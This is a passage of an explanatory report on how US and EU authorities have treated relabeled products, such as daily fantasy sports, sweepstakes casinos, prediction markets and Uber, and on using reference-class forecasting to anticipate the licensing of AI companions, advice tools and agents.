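# How Regulators Respond to Relabeled Technology Products, and What Past Cases Suggest for AI Companions, Advice and Agents

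## What relabeling is, and how past cases can support a forecast

Relabeling means offering a product that serves the same purpose as a regulated one under a description that puts it in a less regulated legal category. For example, companies have offered sports bets as financial contracts and described taxi rides as matches made by software. Public authorities have banned some of these products, licensed others, and left a few alone for years.

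A companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) system built or used to sustain a personal relationship with its user over many conversations, and some users treat it much as they would a counselor. Other AI products give advice on health, law or money. AI agents answer questions and also take actions for their users, such as buying, booking or trading. A human who did this work for a living would often need a license. Earlier relabeled products are the obvious place to look for evidence when forecasting whether the companies selling the software will need one too, and how soon.

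What a product is called can affect which regulator oversees it, as betting on a football game shows. In 39 US states and the District of Columbia, an adult can place a bet with a sportsbook, a bookmaker operating under state rules. The same person can also buy an event contract on a prediction market, an exchange such as Kalshi. An event contract is tradable and pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, in this case a win for one team. Either way, the customer puts money down before the game and collects if the team wins. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for derivatives, oversees the exchange, while a state gambling regulator oversees the sportsbook.

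*Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026), a survey by the US Congressional Research Service, describes large practical differences. Customers can buy event contracts in Texas, California and nine other states that still ban sports betting. Buyers generally need to be 18, while sportsbook customers generally need to be 21. The exchanges mostly do not pay the sports gambling taxes that casinos and sportsbooks pay. *Prediction Markets A New Frontier*, a brief for lawmakers from the National Conference of State Legislatures, treats the choice between "financial trade" and "wager" as deciding whether a state has any authority at all. A state that accepts the new label can still tax the exchanges. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that in July 2026 North Carolina recognized the CFTC's exclusive authority and required no state gambling license, but imposed a 6 percent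 tax on the exchanges' net trading fee revenue from the state.

Legal scholars have an older and wider term, regulatory arbitrage, for arranging a business or transaction to exploit differences between rules. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, separates a jurisdictional kind, such as moving profits to a low-tax country, from a categorical kind, which exploits the different treatment of two products that work alike. Relabeling is close to the categorical kind, and it usually involves a real difference as well as a new name. In one of Pollman's examples, the internet radio company Pandora bought a broadcast radio station to claim a cheaper royalty category. Similarly, an event contract can be resold before the game, and Uber owns no taxis. Companies base their legal arguments on such differences, and the dispute is over whether the differences matter.

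Nor is every mismatch between a product and the rules a dodge. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, distinguish End-runs around ambiguous laws and the use of express Exemptions from plain Gaps, where lawmakers never imagined the new business, and from Solutions, where the new business removes the problem behind the rule. Their example of a gap is fire safety. An inspection system designed for a 500-room hotel with full-time staff fits badly on a homeowner who rents out a spare bedroom ten days a year. Most relabeling belongs with the end-runs and the exemptions. Lawyers often call an exemption written into a statute a carve-out, and a company that can point to one starts in a stronger position than a company relying on vague wording. (Some firms go further and make changing the law part of the business plan, which Pollman and Barry,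 in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, treat as a strategy of its own.)

### Formal and functional tests

Officials can use a formal or a functional test to decide which category a product belongs to. A formal test considers what the contract calls the product, how the company has registered, and which words the statute uses. A functional test considers what the product does and ignores what it is called. In principle, relabeling works well against a formal test but badly against a functional one.

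The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant Uber Technologies, Inc.'s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015) applies a functional test, looking at what Uber did rather than how it described itself. Drivers had sued for employee protections. Uber replied that it was a technology company whose software generated "leads" for independent transport businesses, so drivers performed no service for it. The court noted that Uber set fares without consulting drivers, typically kept about 20 percent, and earned nothing unless a ride took place. Uber also screened drivers and dropped those with poor ratings. "Uber does not simply sell software; it sells rides," the court wrote, adding that Yellow Cab did not become a technology company by dispatching its taxis over the radio. Uber's reasoning would make almost every modern firm a technology company.

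A footnote in the same order records that the company began as UberCab and dropped "Cab" after San Francisco objected that the name marketed it as a cab company. Another footnote describes a case where the technology label worked. A hearing officer at the California Labor Commission had ruled against a driver on the ground that Uber was in technology and not in transportation. The decision had one paragraph of analysis, and the driver had no lawyer. A functional test protects people only when someone with the resources to assemble the facts asks for it.

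It also makes outcomes less certain. California's test for employment depends mainly on the right to control the work, but courts also weigh thirteen secondary factors, and no single factor is decisive. The court noted that California judges had once found a worker to be an independent contractor despite his company uniform, while a federal appeals court later counted FedEx's uniform requirement as evidence that its drivers were employees. The drivers in the Uber case won only a presumption in their favor, and the court left the final classification to a jury. Companies can fairly object that if nobody can predict how fourteen considerations will add up, a firm that picks the favorable reading is not obviously cheating.

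European judges reached a similar view of Uber through similar reasoning. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), a Barcelona taxi drivers' association argued that Uber competed unfairly because neither it nor its drivers held the required licenses. If Uber's service had counted as an "information society service", the EU's category for online services, the lack of licenses could not have made its practices unfair. The court found that the app was indispensable to both drivers and passengers and that Uber had decisive influence over the conditions under which the drivers worked. It classified the whole as a transport service, which each member state may regulate.

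Much depends on whose classification applies until a regulator acts. An exchange registered with the CFTC can list an event contract without prior approval by certifying that the contract complies with the law, so the exchange's classification applies until the agency intervenes. The CFTC can review such contracts and reject some of them, but its current leadership had not used that power as of August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

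### Who can act, and how

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and federal agencies enforce them. The CFTC regulates derivatives, the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates investments, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines and tobacco, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues unfair and deceptive business practices generally. An agency can take a company to court or order it to stop. It can also write a general rule through rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. These steps take time, and new leadership can undo them. The CFTC proposed a rule on event contracts in June 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* recounts that the CFTC withdrew the proposal in February 2026, along with a staff advisory from September 2025. A new proposal followed in June 2026.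 Neither a proposal nor a staff advisory binds anyone in the way a final rule does, so an agency can issue several of them without changing a product's legal status.

States handle most of the licensing that ordinary people encounter, including for gambling, insurance, medicine and law, though cities often license taxis. Each state also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue companies under consumer protection law and publish a formal opinion on whether a product is legal. The quickest tool at either level is a cease-and-desist order, an official demand that a company stop an allegedly unlawful activity. Officials can usually send one without going to court first. The company may then comply, negotiate or sue.

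If a relabeling company sues, it will often invoke preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, or state law displaces local law. Kalshi did so after New Jersey's gaming regulator told it that its sports contracts were sports wagers requiring a state license. A federal district court temporarily barred the state from enforcing its rules, and an appeals court upheld that order in April 2026 (*Prediction Markets at a Crossroads*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). Courts elsewhere have divided. Preemption appeals to relabeling companies because a federal label, if courts accept it, can block every state regulator at once.

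The European Union also has two levels of authority, the EU itself and its member states. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, while directives require each state to pass matching national law. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and national courts must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law. In the United Kingdom, Parliament legislates and national regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the Gambling Commission license and supervise firms, so a financial or gambling product there usually faces one main regulator, while an American one may face dozens.

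### Forecasting from a class of past cases

We can predict how officials will treat a new product by studying its features, the relevant statutes and the current politics, or by looking at what happened to similar products. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that people rely far too heavily on the details of the case at hand, which they called singular information, and too little on the record of similar cases, which they called distributional information. When forecasting a new novel's sales, for example, the the author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales of other novels are distributional. Later writers call a forecast based on the details the inside view and one based on similar cases the outside view.

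Kahneman had seen the difference firsthand. He was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how comparable teams had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team continued anyway and took eight years to finish.

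The set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can be used to forecast it is the reference class, and how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred within the class is the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the class and then making a disciplined adjustment for the case at hand. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The editor believes that, shown two manuscripts, she would pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Doubling that figure and subtracting one gives 0.6, on a scale where 0 is coin-flipping and 1 is perfect foresight. The corrected forecast keeps that fraction of the distance between the average and the guess:

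4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no foresight at all should just answer 4,000.

Kahneman and Tversky did the same for the margin of error. Under standard statistical assumptions, if outcomes in the class span a range of width *c*, the range for a single case has width *c*√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.4, which would be respectable in most social forecasting, the range narrows by only 8 percent. So even a feature that predicts regulators' behavior moderately well would leave the forecast for any one AI product nearly as uncertain as one based on the class alone. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically.

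Its best-known application is in public works. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes the method as choosing a class of past projects, establishing the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project within it. Britain's Department for Transport adopted it in 2004. For roads, the class held 172 completed projects, 80 percent of which had come in no more than 32 percent over budget. A sponsor who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32 percent to the estimate, so a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. Sponsors may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. When consultants reviewed a planned Edinburgh tram line in 2004, they added the equivalent figure for rail, 57 percent, to its £255 million base cost and got about £400 million. The promoter,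 working from the details of the project, had allowed about £320 million.

Regulatory history has no set of cases comparable to the 172 roads. Few relabeled products are well documented, officials in one place copy officials in another, and the outcome is often a category, such as a ban, that cannot be averaged. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls obtaining projects with valid data the hardest part of the method, even where budgets and final accounts exist. Flyvbjerg also conceded that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. Both limitations matter considerably for AI.

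A deeper difficulty is that a case belongs to many classes, which lead to different forecasts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Kahneman and Tversky's novel could be grouped with other books by its author, books on its topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broad class supplies plenty of outcomes from unlike cases, and narrowing it to similar cases may leave almost none. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects rival theories of probability as well as those that equate probability with frequency.

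A forecaster could class a companion chatbot with relabeled products, entertainment media, products that worry parents, or medical devices. The past cases in any one class cannot establish that it was the right class to pick, but the forecaster can make a forecast from each of several classes and compare the results. The choice of class hardly matters if the forecasts are similar, but if they differ, the stated uncertainty should include the gap between them.

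### Four dates, three outcomes, seven cases

Comparing cases requires recording the same things about each. Four dates mark the course of a relabeled product:

1. Launch, when the company first sells the product to the public.
2. First official action, when any public authority formally moves against the product or rules on its status. A warning, a lawsuit or a cease-and-desist order is enough.
3. First binding rule or ruling specific to the product, which may be a statute, a final agency rule or a court decision. Proposals and staff advisories do not count.
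4. Settled regime in most of the market, when companies serving most customers work under rules whose basic shape is no longer in serious dispute.

Regulatory lag is the time between a product's commercial launch and an official response to it. A product has a separate lag for each response, so a critic who says regulators took ten years and an official who says they took one may be describing the same history. Some products have not reached the fourth date. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the outcome had not occurred when the data were collected. Leaving them out would make regulators look faster than they are, because it would remove slow cases.

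The outcome is a ban, a license or tolerance. Under a ban, companies cannot lawfully sell the product. Under a license, they can sell it if they follow binding rules, even if the permission is not called a license. Under tolerance, the product stays on sale with no binding rules that fit it, either because officials chose this or because they never made a choice. Biber and colleagues use four categories: Block, Free Pass, OldReg (apply the existing rules) and NewReg (write new ones). Block corresponds to a ban and Free Pass to tolerance, while OldReg and NewReg can each lead to a license. Reassertion is the point at which public authorities bring a relabeled product back under binding rules, old or new, and it includes both bans and licenses. Where states or countries disagree, the coding follows the outcome for most of the market, which hides some variety.

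The evidence comes from seven cases: daily fantasy sports, sweepstakes casinos, binary options, prediction markets, crypto lending, ride-hailing and e-cigarettes. In each, companies sold something similar enough to a regulated product that officials objected, and public records of the dispute give the dates. The cases span gambling, finance, transport and public health, though gambling is overrepresented. A pattern common to all seven would therefore reflect more than the habits of one kind of regulator.

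The cases are not a random sample. They were chosen in 2026, when most of their outcomes were already known, and products that kept their new label without a dispute are easy to overlook, which probably inflates the apparent rate of reassertion. There are also few of them. Even if seven cases drawn at random had all ended in reassertion, the true rate could still be as low as about 65 percent by the usual 95 percent standard.

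## Daily fantasy sports: betting offered as a contest of skill

In fantasy sports, customers assemble imaginary teams of real athletes and score points for what those athletes do in real games. Friends had played season-long versions for decades, usually for small stakes. FanDuel, launched in 2009, and DraftKings, launched in 2012, shortened the contest to a day or a week and sold entries online. Sports betting was illegal in most of the United States at the time, but the companies said they ran contests of skill.

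### How a salary-cap contest works

In a salary-cap contest, the operator gives each athlete a fictional salary based on how well it expects him to play. Each customer picks a lineup whose combined salaries stay under a cap. The cap is too low for a whole team of stars, so customers look for athletes who will play better than their salaries suggest. Lineups lock when the games begin, and the customers whose athletes earn the most points win cash.

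*Opinion No. 23-1001* (Bonta and Kentfield, 2025), a formal opinion from California's attorney general, describes a contest from July 2024. Each entry cost $15, and one person could buy up to 150. The operator offered at most 7,843 entries and guaranteed $100,000 in prizes, from $20,000 for first place down to $35 for places 701 to 1,835. In a full contest, about 77 percent of entries would win nothing and the operator would keep about 15 percent of the fees. The operator would lose money if it sold fewer than 6,667 entries. But unlike a bookmaker, which pays the customers who bet correctly, it had no stake in which athletes played well. Some operators cited this difference as evidence that their customers were competing rather than betting.

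### The legal case for skill

American lawyers usually define gambling by three elements: the customer pays something (consideration), chance affects the result, and the winner gets a prize. Fantasy contests had an entry fee and a prize, so the companies had to argue about chance. Under the dominant-factor test, which most states use, a game is gambling only if chance matters more than skill. Under the stricter material-element test, it is gambling if chance plays a significant part, even if skill matters more. An injury in the first quarter can ruin the best lineup, so a salary-cap contest might count as gambling under the second test but not the first.

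Some states also ban betting on sports whether or not it takes skill, so winning that argument would not have settled whether the contests were legal there. California prohibits bets on any contest of "skill, speed or power of endurance". Courts applying such bans distinguish competing from betting on competitors, so a golfer may pay to enter a tournament with a cash prize, but a spectator may not pay to predict who will win it. The companies replied that their customers were competing, in a separate contest of picking lineups. Bonta and Kentfield answer that any wager can be described as a contest between the people making it.

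The companies could also cite an exemption in federal law. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbids gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal online bets. Its definition of a bet excludes fantasy games that meet certain conditions, such as having prizes fixed in advance and results that reflect customers' relative knowledge and skill. But the act states that it does not alter any state or federal gambling law, so a contest that met the conditions could still be illegal where the customer lived. The Congressional Research Service's *Daily Fantasy Sports* (2016) points out that Congress passed the act when only season-long fantasy sports existed. The act's author later said it was "sheer chutzpah" for a fantasy company to cite the act as its legal basis for existing.

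DraftKings nevertheless described itself on its website as "100% legal", according to InfoLawGroup's *An Overview of the NY AG's Demands On FanDuel and DraftKings* (2015). For several years no authority forced a decision on whether this was true, and the industry operated largely on its own reading of the law.

### The autumn of 2015

Daily fantasy sports companies operated "largely under the radar", according to *Increasing Regulation of Daily Fantasy Sports Games* (Sieron, 2016), until they began advertising heavily at the start of the 2015 football season. In the commercials, ordinary people boasted about their winnings. In 2015 the contests were available in 44 states, and the companies had partnerships with Major League Baseball, the National Basketball Association, Disney and Fox (Roberts, 2015, *Are DraftKings and FanDuel legal?*).

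In early October, news broke that a DraftKings employee had won a large prize on FanDuel. Staff could see which athletes customers were choosing before the public could, and critics compared the episode to insider trading. On October 15, the Nevada Gaming Control Board announced that daily fantasy sports was gambling under state law and that operators needed a sportsbook license. FanDuel and DraftKings said that night they would stop operating in Nevada, as Lake Tahoe News' *Nev. bans unlicensed daily fantasy sports sites* (2015) recounts.

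The companies' growing visibility is a more likely cause of Nevada's decision than the scandal, although the scandal may have hastened the announcement. The board's notice, which Legal Sports Report's *Nevada Gaming Says Daily Fantasy Sports Is Gambling Under State Law* reproduces, refers to a staff analysis lasting "several months", so the work began before the scandal.

New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman was already investigating the insider-trading allegations when he sent DraftKings and FanDuel cease-and-desist orders on November 10, 2015. He wrote in the letters that customers were "clearly placing bets on events outside of their control or influence", according to Fortune's *New York Tells DraftKings, FanDuel to Stop Taking Bets in State* (2015). In a separate statement, he accused the companies of a scheme to "fleece sports fans across the country".

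Both companies fought back in public and in court. Roberts (2015), in *FanDuel, DraftKings file lawsuits against NY Attorney General*, reported that their users rallied outside Schneiderman's office on November 13 and that each company sued to block his order shortly afterwards. DraftKings said it had more than half a million customers in the state. FanDuel had already gathered over 145,000 signatures in two weeks on a petition to protect the "right to play fantasy sports". Pollman and Barry treat the two companies as examples of firms that try to grow too big to ban, because they put growth ahead of profit and then mobilized their customers politically. But FanDuel also asked for regulation that would let it stay in business. It helped set up a new trade association and urged state legislators to adopt consumer protections such as age checks.

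### New York changes the law

Legislators were more receptive to the contests than regulators. Bonta and Kentfield knew of no state or federal regulator who had interpreted a general ban on sports betting as allowing salary-cap contests. Starting in 2016, however, several states passed laws to license the contests, and 24 states expressly allowed some kind of fantasy contest by 2025. Jessop (2018), in *21st Century Stock Market*, found that some states had banned the industry outright, others had regulated it heavily, and a few had let it operate widely.

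New York's legislature heard testimony from the companies and their trade association, and in 2016 declared that fantasy contests were not gambling. The law required operators to register and to announce fixed prizes in advance. It also barred contests that depended on a single athlete, team or game. The attorney general dropped his claim that the contests were illegal gambling.

Jennifer White and other opponents then sued, arguing that the legislature cannot authorize gambling because New York's constitution bans it. Two lower courts agreed, using the material-element test from the state's criminal code. In March 2022 the state's highest court reversed those decisions by four votes to three in *White v. Cuomo*. Chief Judge DiFiore reasoned that the ban dated from 1894, when a game of chance meant one in which chance was "the dominating element", while the stricter material-element wording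 entered the criminal code only in 1965. She concluded that the contests passed the dominant-factor test, citing evidence that skilled players' lineups had beaten randomly generated ones more than 80 percent of the time.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. It shows that skill helps, but people who study horses can also beat random picks, and betting on horses is still gambling. Judge Wilson argued similarly in dissent that a bet on one player's touchdowns is gambling, and that combining several such bets into a points total does not change that. The majority answered that customers play a distinct game against one another. It also deferred heavily to the legislature, requiring the law's opponents to prove it unconstitutional beyond a reasonable doubt. They offered little evidence besides the attorney general's old allegations and a newspaper crossword clue. In *New York Court Changes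 Definition of Gambling*, the gambling scholar I. Nelson Rose, who had predicted the opposite result, complained that the majority reached its decision by changing the definition.

### From fantasy contests to sportsbooks

By then the label mattered much less to FanDuel and DraftKings. A 1992 federal law had barred most states from legalizing sports betting. New Jersey challenged it, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), ruling that Congress cannot order state legislatures to keep a ban in place. States began licensing sportsbooks, and the two companies, which already had well-known brands and many customers who paid to predict athletes' performances, applied for and received the kind of license that Nevada had demanded in 2015. The James Madison Institute (2024), a think tank that accuses the pair of using regulation against smaller rivals, put their combined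 market share at 80 percent. Both became sportsbook partners of the National Football League again in August 2026, according to *The NFL Brings DraftKings and FanDuel Back and Locks Out Prediction Markets* (Tupikova, 2026).

One explanation for their success is fluid categorization, the idea that a company gains by keeping its product's category unsettled, then adopting whichever category benefits it most as the law changes. The companies' switch to sportsbooks fits this explanation, as does their treatment of newer rivals. R Street Institute's *Fantasy Sports and Fantasy Regulation* reports that FanDuel's head of state government relations accused some of these rivals of "running illegal sportsbooks". Schneiderman had made a similar accusation against FanDuel.

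The idea explains less about how the companies survived 2015. Nevada and New York both rejected the skill label once they ruled on it. The business survived in New York because a statute defined the category in detail, and the companies got that statute by lobbying and by having many customers. They were also lucky with *Murphy*, which New Jersey took to the Supreme Court over ordinary sports betting. An unsettled category probably gave FanDuel six years of growth, and the ruling then made the customers it had gained more valuable. Because the two leading companies followed much the same strategy, we cannot use their history to separate the effect of a flexible label from the effects of size and timing.

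### Pick'em contests

The rivals that FanDuel complained about, such as PrizePicks and Underdog, sold a simpler product called a pick'em contest. The customer chooses two or more athletes and predicts whether each will finish above or below a number set by the operator, such as 20 points in a basketball game. The customer usually plays against the operator. One operator charged $100 and paid $300 for two correct predictions, $500 for three and $1,000 for four. A customer with an even chance of getting each prediction right would receive an average of $75 on two picks and $62.50 on three or four, for an average loss of 25 to 37.5 percent of the fee.

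Sportsbooks call a single prediction of this kind a proposition bet and a combination of them a parlay. Pick'em therefore had no neutral operator awarding prizes to competing customers, the feature that had best supported the skill label. Chen's *Disguised Coverages* notes that companies still offered it as fantasy sports in places that prohibited online sports betting. In the second half of 2023, regulators in Wyoming, Florida and Arizona sent letters stating that their sports betting laws applied, and Virginia's attorney general reached the same conclusion that December.

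California's attorney general went further in an opinion issued on July 3, 2025, which concluded that both pick'em and salary-cap contests were illegal sports betting, including pick'em contests in which customers play one another. Underdog had sued to stop the opinion, calling its mere publication an "imminent, existential threat", but lost the day before it appeared, according to Front Office Sports' *California Has Declared Daily Fantasy Sports Are Illegal*. The opinion is advisory. The California Department of Justice (2025) stressed that the department was describing existing law and had no power to change it, and the governor's office said that he disagreed with the outcome. Native American tribes, which have exclusive rights to some gambling in the state, demanded enforcement. In November 2026 PrizePicks was still advertising its app as available in all 50 states.

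The pick'em companies have since chosen different labels. *PrizePicks Wins Ohio Fantasy Contest Operator Licence* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in November that Ohio's casino regulator had licensed PrizePicks as a fantasy contest operator and that the company planned to offer a leaderboard contest there. Regulators in seven states, including Ohio, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, told Underdog that it could not offer both fantasy contests and prediction markets. *Underdog Drops Fantasy in Seven States to Keep Its Prediction Markets Running* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in September that the company had given up fantasy contests in those states. Within days Underdog sued five states to stop them from applying gambling law to its event contracts, and by November it had also sued Missouri.

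### The four dates

For salary-cap contests, the dates are:

1. **Launch:** 2009, when FanDuel opened.
2. **First official action:** October 2015, when Nevada demanded a license.
3. **First binding rule:** 2016, when states began passing licensing laws.
4. **Settled regime in most of the market:** March 2022, when *White v. Cuomo* upheld New York's law. This date is a judgment call, since many states had licensed the contests earlier and California still has no such law.

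The outcome for daily fantasy sports is a license. The lags from FanDuel's launch are about six, seven and thirteen years, but Nevada acted within weeks of the 2015 advertising campaign. Pick'em is a censored case, meaning that its final outcome is not yet known. Officials were acting against it by July 2023, and in December 2026 its status still varied from state to state.

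## Sweepstakes casinos: casino games offered as a promotional giveaway

Sweepstakes casinos are websites and apps that offer slots, blackjack, roulette and poker and pay out winnings in cash. Most US states do not license online casinos, so the operators present the games as a promotion, like the prize draws that brands run to sell products. Fantasy sports companies had argued that skill decided their contests. That argument is implausible for slot machines, so sweepstakes casinos argue instead that their customers do not pay to gamble.

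### How the two coins work

Customers buy Gold Coins, which they can play with but cannot cash in. The operator adds Sweeps Coins to the package as a "free" gift, and customers can exchange those for money or gift cards.

Chumba Casino, run by the Australian company VGW, is one of the most popular sweepstakes casinos. It normally charges $30 for a package of 10 million Gold Coins and 30 Sweeps Coins, according to Legal Sports Report. Each Sweeps Coin is worth $1 in prizes, but the customer must bet it once and needs at least 100 to cash out, according to SportsGrid. A customer who buys this package and bets her Sweeps Coins on a slot game is down $30 if she loses them all, or up $70 if she turns them into 100 and cashes out. The Gold Coins don't affect either result, and depositing $30 at a licensed online casino would have much the same effect.

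That price is typical. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who is suing VGW, alleges that the company's customers receive at least one Sweeps Coin for every dollar they spend.

The legal theory depends on the three elements of gambling: consideration, chance and a prize. *AB 831* (2025), an analysis of California's ban by the state's Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, explains how each type of coin is supposed to lack one of them. Customers pay for Gold Coins but cannot win anything of value with them, so there is no prize. Sweeps Coins can win money, but the operator does not sell them and will also give them to anyone who asks, for example by mail, so there is no consideration. The argument works only if a court considers the two types of coin separately.

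Sweepstakes casinos offer a free route because ordinary promotions rely on one. A soft-drink company can print prize codes under its bottle caps if it also sends codes to people who write in. But most people who buy the drink want it, and it is hard to see why many people would pay $30 for Gold Coins alone. The committee noted that prosecutors had sometimes challenged sweepstakes whose free entry was burdensome, hidden or useless in practice.

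### Cafés and virtual chips

An earlier version of the product operated from internet cafés in California, which sold computer time or phone cards and gave customers sweepstakes points with each purchase. Customers used the points at terminals that looked like slot machines, although a central server had already determined the results. The state legislature banned these games in business establishments in 2014. A year later, in *People ex rel. Green v. Grewal*, the California Supreme Court held that the café systems were illegal slot machines. By the committee's account, the court regarded the sale of internet time as a subterfuge and refused to assess the server, software and terminals separately. This functional test would seem to apply equally well to a website that sells Gold Coins, but California did not extend the 2014 ban to websites until 2025.

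In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), a federal appeals court weakened the other half of the theory by ruling that a casino app was illegal gambling under Washington State law. Customers could not cash in the app's virtual chips, but the court found that the chips were still a thing of value because they let customers keep playing. A $155 million class action settlement followed in 2020, according to JD Supra's *State AGs Roll the Dice on Gaming*. The ruling relied on Washington's unusually broad definition of a thing of value, so it gave operators a reason to avoid that state but did not settle the question in other states.

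### A decade of growth

According to Pempus's *NY Hits Sweepstakes Casino Giant VGW With $8 Million Penalty*, VGW had operated Chumba in New York since 2012 and added Global Poker in 2016 and LuckyLand Slots in 2018. The research firm Eilers & Krejcik estimated that the industry's revenue grew 89 percent a year between 2019 and 2022, reaching $3.1 billion, and projected more than $8 billion for 2024.

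Officials did little in public for most of this time. One reason may be that the promotional label left gaming regulators and consumer protection agencies unsure which of them was responsible, whereas fantasy sports companies knew which regulator to expect. The head of Wyoming's gaming commission told legislators that complaints about sweepstakes casinos went back and forth between the commission and the state's consumer protection unit in a "constant cycle" (Chaffin (2026), in *Wyoming Eyes Sweepstakes Casino Ban*).

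It is unclear which state acted first. VGW had left Washington, Michigan, Idaho, Nevada and Connecticut by the spring of 2025, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Banned, Fined, and Redefined* (2025), and some of those exits may have followed pressure from officials. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sent one operator a cease-and-desist letter dated March 7, 2025, and Delaware ordered VGW to stop a few weeks later. In June, James announced that she had sent 26 such letters, according to Legal Sports Report's *New York AG ‘Stops Online Sweepstakes’ With 26 Cease And Desists*. VGW stopped giving out Sweeps Coins in New York that month. In September 2026, it agreed to pay the state $8 million without admitting or denying the attorney general's findings.

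### Ten bans in about a year

Montana's governor signed the first ban on sweepstakes casinos in May 2025. Connecticut followed in June, New Jersey in August, California in October and New York in December. Indiana, Maine, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Tennessee enacted bans in the first half of 2026. Oklahoma's legislators overrode their governor's veto, and the law took effect on November 1, 2026. Penalties range from civil fines of up to $100,000 in Indiana to ten years in prison in Montana.

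Two law-firm surveys together identify ten state bans, and they are a firmer basis for a count than other published tallies, which vary. Venable's *States Escalate Crackdown on Sweepstakes Casinos and Supporting Companies* (2026) covers the five statutes from 2025, and *Sweepstakes Casino Laws in 2026* (Reid, Schaller and Nelson, 2026) covers the five from 2026. Iowa could count as an eleventh, since it prohibited unlicensed sweepstakes in May 2026 and let its gaming regulator issue cease-and-desist orders, but its law does not single out the two-coin model. Among the other tallies, Everything-PR (2026) counts at least eight states, leaving out Connecticut and Montana. Sweepsy's *Bill & Law Tracker* counts 12 because it includes Idaho and Washington, where older laws keep the operators out. Legal Sports Report lists 14 states where the casinos are not legal, adding Michigan and Nevada.

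In several states, most sweepstakes casinos left before a statute banned them. Tennessee's attorney general sent letters to nearly 40 of them, and all had agreed to leave by December 2025, five months before the governor signed the ban. Most operators had also left New York by the time its law took effect, according to Legal Sports Report's *NY Sweepstakes Ban Bill Signed As Other States File For ’26* (2025). Louisiana's governor vetoed a ban in 2025 because he considered the activity already illegal, then signed one the next year. The bans made the law clearer and the penalties heavier, but attorneys general and gaming regulators had already used existing laws to push out many operators.

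### Opponents with something to lose

The Yuhaaviatam of San Manuel Nation, a tribe that operates a casino, sponsored California's ban, AB 831. It argued that voters had given tribes exclusive rights to slot machines and that sweepstakes casinos were taking those rights away. The bill's other supporters included the American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos, and the slot machine maker Light & Wonder. Tax authorities also objected to sweepstakes casinos, and in September 2025 Louisiana's revenue department sued VGW and another operator for $44 million in sales taxes, interest and penalties. When Arkansas's attorney general sued VGW in November 2026, he cited about $66 million in taxable sales in the state (Thompson, 2026, *Arkansas sues VGW, citing about $66 million in taxable state sales*).

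Tribes and casinos could have raised the same legal objections in 2015, but the industry probably had not yet grown large enough to be worth fighting. California produced nearly 20 percent of the industry's US revenue by one estimate, yet the state Assembly gave final approval to AB 831, which bans sweepstakes casinos, by 63 votes to 0 (Sweepsy's *California Legislature Passes Sweeps Casinos Ban* (2025)). FanDuel and DraftKings had sports leagues and media companies as partners when they faced similar opposition. VGW launched its trade group, the Social Gaming Leadership Alliance, only around the time that the first states were passing bans.

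Legislators could also copy one another. Most of the statutes similarly describe an online game that uses a dual-currency system and simulates casino gambling. Once one state had a workable definition, the next needed much less time to write its own, so the ten bans are weaker evidence than ten independent decisions would be.

### Liability for suppliers

Many operators are based abroad, where a state attorney general has little power over them. States can often act more easily against the companies that process the operators' payments, supply their games and check their customers' locations. In an earlier effort against the cafés, California's attorney general won a multimillion-dollar judgment against a Canadian company that supplied their software.

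New York and California wrote their bans to cover companies that support sweepstakes casinos, and Louisiana, Maine, Oklahoma and Tennessee followed. California's law lists banks, payment processors, geolocation providers, game suppliers, platform providers and media affiliates. An early version would have made it a crime to support a sweepstakes casino even unknowingly. The Social Gaming Leadership Alliance objected that payment companies cannot monitor their clients' promotions, and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that prosecutors might treat ordinary players as supporters. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 831* (2025) raised the same concerns. Legislators then limited the offense to companies that act "knowingly and willfully" (quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Bans Online "Sweepstakes Casinos"*).

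A supplier risks losing its gaming licenses as well as the revenue from one client. Maine's law, for example, requires the state to revoke any gaming license that a violator holds. Suppliers began leaving before California's ban became law. The game developer Pragmatic Play announced in September 2025 that it would stop licensing games to US sweepstakes casinos, and within days 11 vendors had restricted their games on Stake.us in California. Suppliers were also worried about litigation, because a California lawsuit had just named several of them as defendants. In August 2026, Florida's attorney general sued the payment processors Worldpay and Trustly along with VGW and Stake (Mamudi (2026), in *Florida AG files complaints against sweepstakes casinos and leading payment processors*).

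### The case for a license

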